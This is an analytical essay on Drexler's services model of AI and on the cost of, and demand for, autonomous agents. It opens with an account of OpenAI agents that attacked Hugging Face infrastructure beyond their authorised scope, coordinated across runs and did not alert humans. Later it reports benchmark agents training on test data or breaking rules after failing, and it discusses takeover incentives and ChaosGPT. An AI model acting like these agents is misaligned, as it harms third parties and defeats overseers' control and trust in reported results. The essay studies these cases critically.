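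The agents understood what OpenAI wanted. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote, meaning Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that declined to take part and another that vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering. But Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely limited what the agents did. Only three to six agents seem to have considered alerting a human, and none tried.

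The limits on individual runs also failed to limit the project. Some agents passed on their findings before their runs ended. The one that started the main message board handed its research to another agent with the same task and a larger budget, and that agent then sent out hundreds of assignments. Others agreed to experiments that risked their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the group. In effect, the agents had built something like the planner, the executor and the lasting record for themselves, so the work could continue after any individual agent's run ended.

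Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity, says in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", citing the scale of the cooperation and the ambition of the agents' projects. A commenter on her essay preferred a simpler explanation, that the systems were trying very hard to complete their task. That explanation is enough to show that a bounded task can lead to behaviour that looks unbounded, but it doesn't fit well with agents giving up their own tasks to help others. Some of those agents did reason, however, that their own chances were already close to zero.

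Drexler's argument concerns training a system for a bounded task. The incident involved giving a bounded task to a system that developers had trained for many things, and how far it counts against him depends on that difference. The main model in the attack was a general one that OpenAI used for internal research, and CyberScoop quotes the company's description of it as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI had also trained it to collaborate with other agents. The Next Web reports OpenAI's finding that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when the proper tools failed. If so, optimisation did shape their behaviour, as Drexler would expect, but it shaped them to succeed by whatever means were available, and the instruction to attack one program came after that training.

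Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* offers a more general version of this explanation, in which training a model to complete tasks gives it goals at several levels. These would include repeating whatever helped it succeed before and gaining capabilities that make it more successful in general. The incident is consistent with that view but doesn't establish it, because a model that had only learned some bad habits from badly designed tests could behave similarly. It is clearer that the end point written into a task does not by itself remove dispositions a model acquired in training. This matters for most current services, because language models start as general systems and are given specific jobs late in the process.

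This incident doesn't show that ordinary services often behave like this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were operating under reduced safeguards and had been assigned to break into software. Only a small minority of the launched agents joined in, and those that started looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks. OpenAI's technical report, as quoted in Reece (2026), says that agents rarely "gave up" even when tasks looked impossible, and that some took greater risks as they put in more reasoning effort. A model that stopped and reported a broken task might never have reached Hugging Face.

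The agents also showed little sign of having open-ended goals of their own. Their projects kept returning to the scorer. The agent that sent out so many assignments was looking for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and its own target, and it seemed to give up when others found none. Its transcript ends soon afterwards, though, so it may have run out of budget. The investigators also found only rare and weak attempts to avoid detection by humans, as opposed to automated checks.

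Nobody in this case asked a development service for an agent, so the case isn't direct evidence of what one would cost, but it suggests that keeping the agent to its task would be the expensive part. OpenAI's agents took on long projects, divided up the work and pursued resources without being asked to, but OpenAI had much more trouble getting them to stick to the job. A client who wants an agent to run a company would face the same difficulty. If the agent were told to maximise recorded profit, it might find it easier to falsify the records than to earn the money. Preventing that could add a great deal to the cost of a useful agent. A client who skipped this work would pay much less but get a dangerous agent.

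## What it costs today to have AI build an agent

Several research groups have had AI systems build parts of other AI systems, and some have published what it cost. Their experiments allow a rough test of the claim that automated development would make agents cheap to build, at least for agents based on language models. Such an agent has four main costs: pre-training a base model, post-training it, writing a scaffold, and paying for the computing power used at every step the agent takes.

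Today's AI systems are nowhere near comprehensive services. Better systems would presumably do the same work for less, so a similar agent will probably cost less to build later than it does now. Current prices are much less useful for estimating the cost of a kind of agent that nobody yet knows how to build.

### Scaffolds written by AI

A model that can write code can also write a scaffold. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) used one language model, the "meta agent", to design scaffolds for another. The meta agent starts with an archive of well-known designs, such as one that tells the model to reason step by step. It proposes a new design, writes the code and checks twice that the idea is new. The new scaffold then runs on sample questions, and the meta agent gets up to five attempts to fix any errors. The design and its score go into the archive, and the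 next round begins.

Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write scaffolds over 25 rounds for small visual puzzles from ARC, a test in which each puzzle follows its own hidden rule. The weaker GPT-3.5 then used the scaffolds to solve the puzzles. The best scaffolds beat all five hand-made designs in the comparison. On other tests, the method improved on hand-made designs by 13.6 points out of 100 in reading comprehension and by 14.4% in mathematics. But these scaffolds only answered short questions, and the meta agent that designed them did not get better at designing.

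Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, let the designer improve too, using a coding agent that rewrites its own scaffold. The agent began with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting files. In each of 80 rounds, the program picks a version from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants. Another model reads the logs of that version's failures and proposes one improvement, which the version then writes into its own code. The new version joins the archive only if it can still edit code, and about half could.

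The Darwin Gödel Machine raised its score on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in open-source software, from 20% to 50%. It used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet throughout and never changed the model's parameters, so the whole gain came from the scaffold. The best open-source scaffold that the benchmark's organisers had checked, which people had built around the same model, scored 51% on the same 200 tasks. One run of the system took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

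Zhang and colleagues also ran two reduced versions for about $10,000 each. The version without an archive reached 23%, and the version that kept the original designer throughout reached 39%, so letting the designer improve seems to have added 11 points. A development service could get the same gain by replacing its old designer with a better one, without its products having to modify themselves, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Drexler's view that self-modification brings no practical benefit.

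A client would have had no reason to spend the $22,000, because the scaffold that scored 51% was free to download. The experiment is better evidence about labour than about price, since a model did work that would otherwise have taken skilled engineers. A scaffold's benefits also don't always carry over to other models. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run raised the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19% to 59.5%. But another scaffold, which Zhang and colleagues developed on a set of programming exercises using OpenAI's o3-mini, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on those exercises only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

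Later systems have loosened some of the remaining restrictions. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change the rule it uses to pick versions from the archive, but Hyperagents makes the improvement procedure itself editable, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers two more systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive a whole family of versions is, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. If agents can do this reliably, the scaffold will hardly be a separate expense, because a builder could start with a crude one and let the agent improve it on the job.

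### Post-training in ten hours

Post-training changes the model itself, which takes more computing power and more specialised knowledge. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could post-train a model on their own. Each agent gets a base model, a target test, one Nvidia H100 (a processor widely used for AI) and ten hours. It has internet access but no starter code or training data. The four base models are small, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven tests cover mathematics, science, programming, health advice, creative writing and function calling, which means choosing the correct inputs for a software tool.

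In one of these jobs, Claude Opus 4.5 had to train Google's Gemma-3-4B to write short programs. It found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. The run timed out after almost six hours, with 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, tracked down a missing file that was causing an error, and trained once more on 30,000 examples. Gemma's score rose from zero to 37.3%. The job took nine hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees. Rank and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, which would add $23 to $28.

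The bill was about $30, but the developers' own post-trained versions of the four models average 71.5% on the same test. Across all seven tests, agents have closed much of the gap with the developers' versions since late 2025.

| System | Average score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Base models without post-training | 7.5 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (released September 2025) | 9.9 | Rank and colleagues |
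| Claude Opus 4.5 (released November 2025) | 17.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Base models shown a few worked examples | 18.1 | Rank and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | Rank and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 | *TrainExplorer* |
| GLM-5.2 in a specialised scaffold | 39.0 | *TrainExplorer* |
| Developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 | Rank and colleagues |

Scores in the lower half of this range are limited evidence of skill. A base model often fails because it gives its answer in the wrong format, and showing it a few worked examples, without any training, raises its score to 18.1. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers. Scores above 30 are better evidence of skill, and several systems have now achieved them.

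*TrainExplorer* (2026) describes the specialised scaffold in the table. It gives the agent a library of more than 300 research papers to choose methods from, and makes it change one component at a time so it can tell which change helped. GLM-5.2 scored 31.7 in an ordinary coding scaffold and 39.0 in this one. Cheaper scaffolds can therefore also make post-training cheaper.

These scores are hard to compare with the work of human teams. According to Rank and colleagues, official post-training takes thousands of hours of processor time, whereas the agents had ten. But the official versions have to be good at many tasks, and each agent trained its model for a single test. Such narrow training suits some tests better than others. With *TrainExplorer*, the models averaged 92% on function calling, compared with 85% for the official versions, but only 11.4% in competition mathematics, compared with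 29.2%.

Function calling is the test closest to what an agent needs, so someone who wants a small component that operates tools can already get a good one for about the price of a meal out. But such a component isn't an agent. None of these small models could run a company, and the experiments don't show that the same methods would work as well on a model a hundred times larger.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, tested whether a fairly small open-weight model could learn to do the post-training. They turned research papers and existing tests into 281 practice tasks and had stronger models attempt them. They kept 324 sessions that avoided common mistakes and produced a measurable improvement, then trained a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model on them. Its PostTrainBench score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, slightly above GPT-5.5's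 27.8 in the same set-up. So the model that does the building is becoming cheap, although Gao and colleagues have not yet used theirs to train its own successor.

Other groups report higher scores on Qwen3-4B alone, the base model agents usually do best with. *RSI-Master* (2026) reports 54.5, while Gao and colleagues list about 64 for the official version. *RSI-Prime* (2026) reports 48.2 against 61.2 on a later version of the benchmark, but its training data overlapped with one of the tests. All of these groups measured their own systems.

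Some agents cheated. Rank and colleagues used a language model to check for violations, and it flagged Claude Opus 4.6, their best performer, 12 times in 84 runs for training on test material. Another agent noted early on that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, but did so about four and a half hours later, after repeated failures. A client who pays $30 for a model also has to check whether its score is genuine, which could easily cost more than the training.

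After failing to train one of the Qwen base models, Kimi K2.5 submitted the version that Qwen's developers had already post-trained. This broke the benchmark's rules, but a client who just wants a capable model should use the post-trained version too, because it is free.

### Engineering without good research

In all these experiments, a computer can score the result, so an agent can keep trying things until the score improves. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent had six days,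 $3,000 for model fees and a separate budget for processors. Those researchers then reviewed the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues stepped in to fix a fault in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

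The research was poor. Human reviewers gave the papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible ideas, often close to the original authors' ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones within ten hours after weak tests on small datasets. One agent tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human reviewers, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Each agent spent less than half of its fee budget, so lack of money was not the problem.

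Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI system had written them. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and saw nearly all the same failures. They also point out that nobody knows how much of AI development at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a known score.

Their results affect the cost premise differently for different kinds of agents. Joining an existing model to a scaffold, tools and a memory is engineering, which AI systems can now mostly handle. If a unified agent needs one of the conceptual breakthroughs Drexler had in mind, today's systems would probably be bad at finding it.

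The companies' own reports also describe partial automation. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers multiple weeks, but this claim doesn't appear in the 81-page document on the models' safety and abilities. In September, Help Net Security reported that, according to OpenAI, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. If that figure is typical, a client today still needs someone competent on hand, whose wages could exceed every other cost of a small project.

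### Falling prices, and one that rises

An agent costs money to run once it is built. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and past prices for running language models on standard tests and found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, they estimate that better algorithms alone cut the price by a factor of about three a year.

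*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that algorithms contribute a factor of 3.22 a year, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.54 to 6.75. That figure comes from work by Gundlach's group, so it isn't independent confirmation. The same paper cites total price declines by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reason for these declines is that developers can spend more on training to get a model that is cheaper to run. Cutting running costs by a factor of ten takes roughly ten to a hundred times as much training. Developers have therefore already paid for some of users' savings through extra training.

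Gundlach and colleagues also found that the price of running the best available models rises by a factor of three to 18 a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. Whether the falling or the rising price matters depends on what makes an agent dangerous. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, and running one at that level first costs $1 million a year. If prices fall by a factor of five to ten each year, running the same agent two years later costs between $10,000 and $40,000 a year. But if an agent is dangerous only when it is at least as capable as the systems defending against it, as Drexler's argument about superpowers suggests, its owner has to keep up with the best models and pay the rising price.

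Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* compares two of the strongest models of autumn 2026. At the models' cheapest settings, a benchmark task currently costs an average of $0.82 with GPT-6 Astra and $2.37 with Claude Fable 5.1. An agent that did one such task every hour would cost about $7,200 a year with GPT-6 Astra and $20,800 with Claude Fable 5.1. Real work could cost far more or far less, since a benchmark task is only a rough unit of work.

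### Two builders

To make an agent that works around the clock for a year, one builder might use an existing model, while another might insist on training one from scratch.

The cost of pre-training has to be estimated. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Training a model with 4 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 240 sextillion operations. If an H100 processor performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, training would take about 167,000 processor-hours. At the rental prices Rank and colleagues use, a model of this size, similar to the larger ones in their benchmark, would cost roughly $420,000 to $500,000 to pre-train, excluding wages, data and failed attempts.

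| Cost | Starts from an existing model | Starts from nothing, with a small model |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | $0 | $420,000 to $500,000 |
| Post-training | $0, or about $30 for a small specialist | $5,000 to $30,000, assuming 2,000 to 10,000 processor-hours |
| Scaffold | $0 to $22,000 | $0 to $22,000 |
| Running for a year | $7,200 to $20,800 | $22,000 to $26,000, for one rented H100 |
| Total | About $7,000 to $43,000 | About $440,000 to $580,000 |

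The builder who starts from nothing pays at least ten times as much and gets a far worse agent, because a model with 4 billion parameters is much weaker than GPT-6 Astra. A fairer comparison would use a model with a hundred times as many parameters, trained on the same amount of text. By the rule of thumb, pre-training alone would then cost $42 million to $50 million, and the builder with the existing model would pay about a thousandth as much, or less.

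Neither total includes labour or the cost of keeping an agent to its task. The attack on Hugging Face suggests that this second cost could be high. The builder who spends less gets an ordinary 2026 agent, which may need human help with a job that takes half a day. The figures support the cost premise for agents of that kind, but they don't show that an agent able to pursue a goal competently for years would be equally cheap.

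The low price also depends on other people's spending at almost every stage. Someone else pre-trained the model and, in most cases, post-trained it. The scaffold may be a free download. Even the agents that did their own post-training relied on public datasets, and some used larger models as teachers. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did this in 10 of its runs.

This doesn't refute the objection, which is about what an agent costs after the services exist, when somebody must already have paid for the models behind them. But it does mean the premise about cost depends on clients having access to those models. A developer who rents out a model could refuse a client's order, and if every developer refused, the price of an agent could jump from thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Open-weight models prevent that jump for agents at their own level of capability, because anyone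 with a copy can build on it without paying for the pre-training again.

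## Whether anyone would ask for an agent

Even at a few thousand dollars, an agent is a waste of money if a service does the job just as well. The demand premise is that somebody will want one anyway. Drexler thinks there is surprisingly little reason to want one. Section 12 of his report is titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", and in section 27 he argues that competition gives people little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI systems.

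### Buyers want results

Drexler considers two reasons for thinking that agents are unavoidable: self-improving AI might produce them as a by-product, or they might be so valuable that nobody could resist building them. Automated research addresses the first, since it improves the technology without a self-improving agent. He answers the second by arguing that people value an AI system for what it does, such as driving a car, caring for a patient, disarming an opponent or proving a theorem. They care how well it does the job and how much time, money and effort it takes to obtain.

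None of these jobs needs every ability, and comprehensive services can by definition do them all, so an agent would add nothing. Services also come with things that ordinary buyers already pay for, such as well-tested parts and competing proposals. Drexler expects curiosity and old ambitions to lead some people towards agents. But he considers military and economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare stronger motives, and says they "do not in themselves call for such agents".

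Competition looks like the hardest case for his argument, because a rival who lets AI decide everything might win. He accepts this for tactical decisions, since a committee can't steer a defensive missile and trading programs act faster than any person. Strategy is different because the stakes are higher, there is usually more time, and people may not agree on what a good outcome is. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so a leader who chooses among them loses only the time it takes to choose.

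People can also take their time deciding in advance how to act quickly. American planners have revised their nuclear strategy over decades, and it provides for an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. In an emergency, a leader could glance at a list of good options and pick one by instinct. Giving up the choice altogether would bring increasing risks and diminishing benefits, so Drexler expects senior people to keep it.

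This is a strong argument against the idea that competition will push *everyone* towards agents, but it covers less than the title of section 12 might suggest. The title refers to self-modifying agents, and Drexler says elsewhere in the report that general, intelligent agent services "are surely useful". His doubts are about the demand for agents with open-ended goals of their own.

### Whether one system would outperform many

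Shah disagreed with Drexler mainly about performance. He thought deep learning had shown that a system trained end to end, from raw input to finished result, outperforms one that people assemble from separately designed parts. End-to-end systems had already overtaken assembled ones in image recognition and language processing, and in 2019 they seemed to be doing the same in robotics.

Two years later he put the claim more carefully. For any task, the end-to-end system does better on the kind of cases it was trained on once data, computing power and model capacity pass some threshold. Below that threshold, the structured system usually does better. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so at any given time people would use structured systems for the hardest tasks and end-to-end systems for the rest, with the boundary moving steadily towards harder tasks. He also granted that structured systems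 would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

Richard Ngo, in *Comments on CAIS* (2019), summed up his objections as a dilemma. If each service is powerful, it is hard to make sure it is safe on its own, but if the services are weak, they are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's example was writing the comments themselves. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, kept revising it as he wrote, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. If one service understands an idea and another writes the essay, it isn't clear how the first would convey its understanding to the second. Ngo didn't object to modules as such, but he thought that a developer who insisted on modules with roles people could understand would lose to one who let training determine the division of labour. Calling the learned modules "services"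 would then not make them safer, since one could equally call each lobe of the human brain a service.

Ngo also pointed out that somebody or something has to combine the services. An overseer that could do this for any task would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability, and enough time on each job to carry out complex plans. If it pursued a goal, it could use all the other services to achieve that goal.

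In the emails that Shah posted, Drexler replied that "end to end" makes sense for one task but not for a broad range of them, because different tasks start from different inputs and end in different outputs. He expected direct links between fields such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics and ancient Greek to be sparse, and he thought this sparseness was inherent in the tasks. Shah suspected that it came from the limits of human thinking, though he admitted he didn't know how to argue for this. Drexler said that services that do depend on each other could exchange dense numerical representations, and that developers could train them together. Shah said that services trained together would become harder to inspect, which would remove much of their safety advantage.

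In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), the economist Robin Hanson treated Drexler's case as a claim about how lumpy tasks are. A lumpy task doesn't divide well into smaller pieces. A commenter on Shah's summary proposed testing this by joining the internal layers of two networks, one that plays a Mario game and one that translates Greek, and seeing whether training makes either network use the other's processing.

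Large language models have since provided a rough version of the test. A single network can handle chemistry, astronomy and Greek and still be competitive, though this doesn't prove that the fields share much internal processing. Shah and Ngo's view of generality was therefore closer to what happened.

Drexler has a better case on how people use the models. His essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from around the start of 2026, argues that systems with many components have become dominant and that coordinating them is now central. He would replace Ngo's all-purpose overseer with several models that compete to propose plans, people who choose among the plans with advice from other models, specialised systems that carry out bounded jobs with fixed budgets, and further systems that assess the results. Ngo had guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer this way, and said the real disagreement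 would then be about how well the divided version competes. The essay doesn't compare the divided version with a single overseer.

But if general systems perform better, that creates demand for *general* systems, not necessarily for unified agents. A hospital that finds one large model better than ten small ones can still use it for one limited task at a time, such as translating a letter. To show that performance creates demand for open-ended agents, one has to show that acting for a long time without direction itself produces better results.

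### Slow people and fast learners

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that agents will beat tools both economically and in intelligence. By a tool he means the kind of AI system Karnofsky had proposed, which leaves every action to a person.

The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. For example, if a trading system spends half its time waiting for a person, speeding up the rest can at most double its speed.

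The law also means that the same person becomes a bigger obstacle as AI improves. Suppose a company takes 89 days to study a market and carry out a plan, and its board takes one day to choose the plan. Removing the board would make the company about 1 percent faster. If AI cuts the 89 days to one and the board still takes a day, removing the board would double the company's speed.

Gwern thinks people will eventually reduce the quality of decisions as well. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, people mostly picked from moves that the program suggested. From around 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square. By the time Gwern was writing, people contributed mostly by preparing openings.

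Drexler can answer the speed argument by saying that a board can approve a strategy covering many possible events, so the company can respond to them without another meeting. He thinks surprises that require an entirely new strategy at superhuman speed will be rare, particularly for leaders who already have superb advice. The chess example is also less worrying for boards. Everyone agrees on what counts as winning at chess, so a person can contribute only better moves. A board also decides what the company is trying to achieve, and this contribution still has value when the AI becomes better at planning.

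War is a harder case for his argument. A commenter on his 2023 essay argued that if one side automates slightly more of its military than the other, it can act before its rival has finished deciding, so each side has to match the other until both have automated everything. Another commenter replied that a self-modifying weapon would fail its acceptance tests, because nobody could be sure that the system in the field was still the one the army had tested, and that an army would use one only if it were already losing. The first commenter answered that the advantage came from having one system monitor the whole situation and act on it, not from self-modification. That sounds right, and a system that can't modify itself would have the same advantage.

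Gwern's less familiar argument is that being able to act makes a system more intelligent, because it can choose which examples to study, how long to think about each, and which experiments to run. Suppose a system has to find the point on a line where one category ends and another begins, to within a thousandth of the line's length. With random examples, it needs on the order of a thousand. If it can choose its examples, it can test the midpoint, discard half the line, and repeat, which takes about ten. In simple problems like this one, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

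A passive learner may make no progress on harder problems. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so there would be nothing to learn from. A system that acts can try its best movement, see the result and improve on it. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves from records of human Go games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman only by playing against itself.

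All of this helps whatever does the learning, which in Drexler's model is the development service, not the finished product. Gwern's argument is therefore a good reason to build active training processes, but it doesn't show that a buyer needs an active learner. Drexler added in 2023 that language models had acquired extensive knowledge of the world with little or no learning through action. This counts against Gwern, but it isn't decisive, because developers have since used reinforcement learning to train their models on long tasks, and OpenAI deliberately made one of its models more persistent.

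Most of Gwern's examples of what people want are also bounded. He says we don't want directions from Google Maps, we want to arrive without driving, and a self-driving car is a service that does that. So Gwern has a strong case against tools that aren't allowed to act, but a weaker one against CAIS, which allows services to act. The exception among his examples is an open-ended goal. He says we don't want stock tips, we want "a money pump spitting cash at us".

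Good advice could itself create demand for an agent. *Tools want to become agents* argues that if someone asks a tool for the best plan within the owner's means, the best plan could well be to let the AI act as an agent, because those means include the AI, which may be better at the work than anything else available. A planning service might tell a board, accurately and without manipulation, that profits would rise if the board stopped meeting and let the AI make its decisions. Drexler would want the service to describe the costs and risks and offer other options, but a board interested only in profit might accept the proposal anyway.

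### An agent that makes money for its owner

Another commenter on Drexler's 2023 essay thought services could meet every need of the productive economy but not the wishes of "an individual who wants more dollars in their bank account". Such a person might value an agent that earns money in any way it can, with little or no supervision.

Services can earn money too, as Drexler could point out. One could look for a gap in the market, another could design a product, and a third could run the advertising. But the owner would still have to decide what to do next, and avoiding those decisions is much of what the owner wants. The owner may therefore prefer an agent even if it is no better at business than the services, because it takes up less of their time.

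Ngo described how companies could also end up with an agent. Once a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep paying the chief executive. It merges its narrow systems into one that makes the decisions, and perhaps tells it to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats. They disagreed about how likely it was.

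Drexler allows that somebody might force senior people out, "perhaps because they have lost the trust of other, more powerful human decision makers". That exception may be large, since investors who see an AI-run competitor earning more could replace a cautious board with one that does what they want.

His argument also assumes that the people who hand over control bear the risks, but when they do it for private gain, they often don't. An agent can therefore be worth buying even if it offers society no compelling value. An owner might spend $40,000 on an agent that has a 5 percent chance of making $1 million. The expected return is $50,000, so the purchase makes sense for someone willing to take the gamble. If the agent causes $10 million of damage to other people, the owner has no financial reason to count that damage unless the law holds them liable, and even then they can't pay more than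 they have.

### A chance of dominance

In 2019, Wei Dai asked why power wouldn't be a compelling motive on its own for building an agent. If someone who built one quickly could take over the world before others had prepared defences, many people might want to try.

Shah guessed that Drexler would say an agent built in a world full of services wouldn't be much more capable than the services, so it couldn't take over. Wei Dai thought this couldn't be Drexler's position, because his report discusses at length how to defend the world against agents in particular. If an agent were no more dangerous than a person with the same services, ordinary policing and military defence would be enough.

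Drexler's 2026 essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives two reasons not to bid for dominance. The first is that nobody can be confident of winning, because rivals may have secret capabilities and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. The second is that advanced AI could increase the world's resources so much that a larger share would hardly be worth fighting for.

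A numerical example shows how strong the second point is. Suppose a country holds half the world's resources, total resources are about to grow a thousandfold, and the country can either keep its half peacefully or gamble on getting 90 percent. Suppose also that if it loses, it has only the resources it has today. Drexler assumes logarithmic utility, so each doubling of resources is worth the same amount. Keeping half is worth ln(1,000), or about 6.9, and winning the gamble is worth ln(1,800), or about 7.5. The gamble is the better choice only if the chance of winning is above 6.9/7.5, or roughly 92 percent. Drexler thinks nobody can be that confident, so he concludes that the incentive to gamble is weak.

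The result depends heavily on what the country wants. If it values each additional unit of resources equally, the gamble becomes worthwhile at about a 56 percent chance of success. If it mainly wants to be ahead of its rivals, or expects them to attack, growth may not make it any less willing to gamble. The calculation also assumes that the peaceful option is secure, and Drexler acknowledges that abundance alone doesn't solve the security problem.

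Still, people who want power may not want an agent. Someone who hopes to rule the world has a strong reason not to build a system that might end up ruling it instead, and could try to use obedient services. An agent would appeal mostly to someone in a great hurry, or to someone who wrongly believed that it would stay loyal. Drexler wrote in 2023 that he expected misaligned people, whether irresponsible, power-seeking or malicious, to be the dominant threat. That is consistent with his doubts about agents, but such people might also order one.

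### The most willing builder

These replies support Drexler fairly well on what most buyers would choose. A hospital or a bank has little use for a system that never stops. But the objection requires only one client who wants an agent, so the average buyer's preference matters much less than that of the most willing person able to build one.

Let *p* be the chance that an actor able to build an unbounded agent tries to do so within some period, and let *n* be the number of such actors. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Nobody has measured *p*, but suppose for illustration that it is 0.1 percent, meaning that 999 in every 1,000 of these actors find the idea unattractive, too risky or wrong. With 1,000 actors, the chance that at least one tries is 63 percent. With 10,000, it is over 99.9 percent.

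To keep the chance at 1 percent with 10,000 able actors, *p* would have to be about one in a million. Arguments that agents offer no compelling value might reduce *p* from 10 percent to 0.1 percent, which would be a great achievement, but they are very unlikely to reduce it to one in a million. The number of able actors matters just as much as *p*, and it grows as costs fall.

The weak point is the assumption that actors decide independently. Able actors read the same news, live under some of the same laws and may rent models from the same few companies, so many of them could hold back for the same reason. If there is a 50 percent chance that a shared restraint stops everyone, and each actor otherwise has a 0.2 percent chance of trying, the overall chance for each is still 0.1 percent.

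| Able actors | Chance of at least one attempt, if all decide independently | The same chance, if a shared restraint has an even chance of stopping everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 43% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

A shared restraint limits the danger in a way that each actor's own good judgement can't. Once many actors are capable, safety depends almost entirely on how likely the restraint is to hold for all of them.

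The builder need not be malicious or greedy. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the "unilateralist's curse", which can arise when several well-meaning people could each take some action on their own. Each person estimates, with some error, whether the action would do more good than harm. If each acts on their own estimate, a harmful action goes ahead when even one person is too optimistic, though nearly everyone else has judged it correctly. A larger group is more likely to include someone who is badly wrong. For agents, *p* would then include the chance that a decent person wrongly concludes that their agent is safe.

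The formula counts attempts, not disasters. An attempt might fail, or produce an agent too weak to matter.

### What people have asked for

Auto-GPT was an early test of demand for autonomous agents. The developer Toran Bruce Richards released it as open-source software in March 2023. A user typed in goals, and the program had GPT-4 break them into steps, search the web, save notes and decide what to do next. It normally asked for permission before each step, but the user could turn this off. It became very popular within weeks, although it often got stuck in loops and finished little.

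The following month, an anonymous user ran a version called ChaosGPT, set to act without asking permission, with goals that included destroying humanity and establishing global dominance. It looked up powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but achieved nothing. This was probably a joke or a stunt. Still, somebody assigned destructive goals as soon as a free program made open-ended goals easy to assign, and a capable agent given such goals as a joke might do real harm.

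The big laboratories entered the market with more restrained products. In January 2025, OpenAI introduced Operator, which used a web browser to do errands such as ordering groceries and asked the user to approve important steps. Anthropic's Claude Code, released the following month, worked on a programmer's files until it had finished a job. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that the laboratories are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and users want it.

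Independent developers went further. In January 2026, the newsletter Exponential View (2026) reported on OpenClaw, a solo developer's agent that had been downloaded tens of thousands of times. Within days there was also a social network for agents. The newsletter's writer soon had an always-on agent of his own, and reported that after a couple of weeks it had cleared a backlog of tasks he would otherwise never have done. He is an enthusiast, and downloads don't show how many people kept using the software, but his account is still evidence that some people want a general system that works unsupervised.

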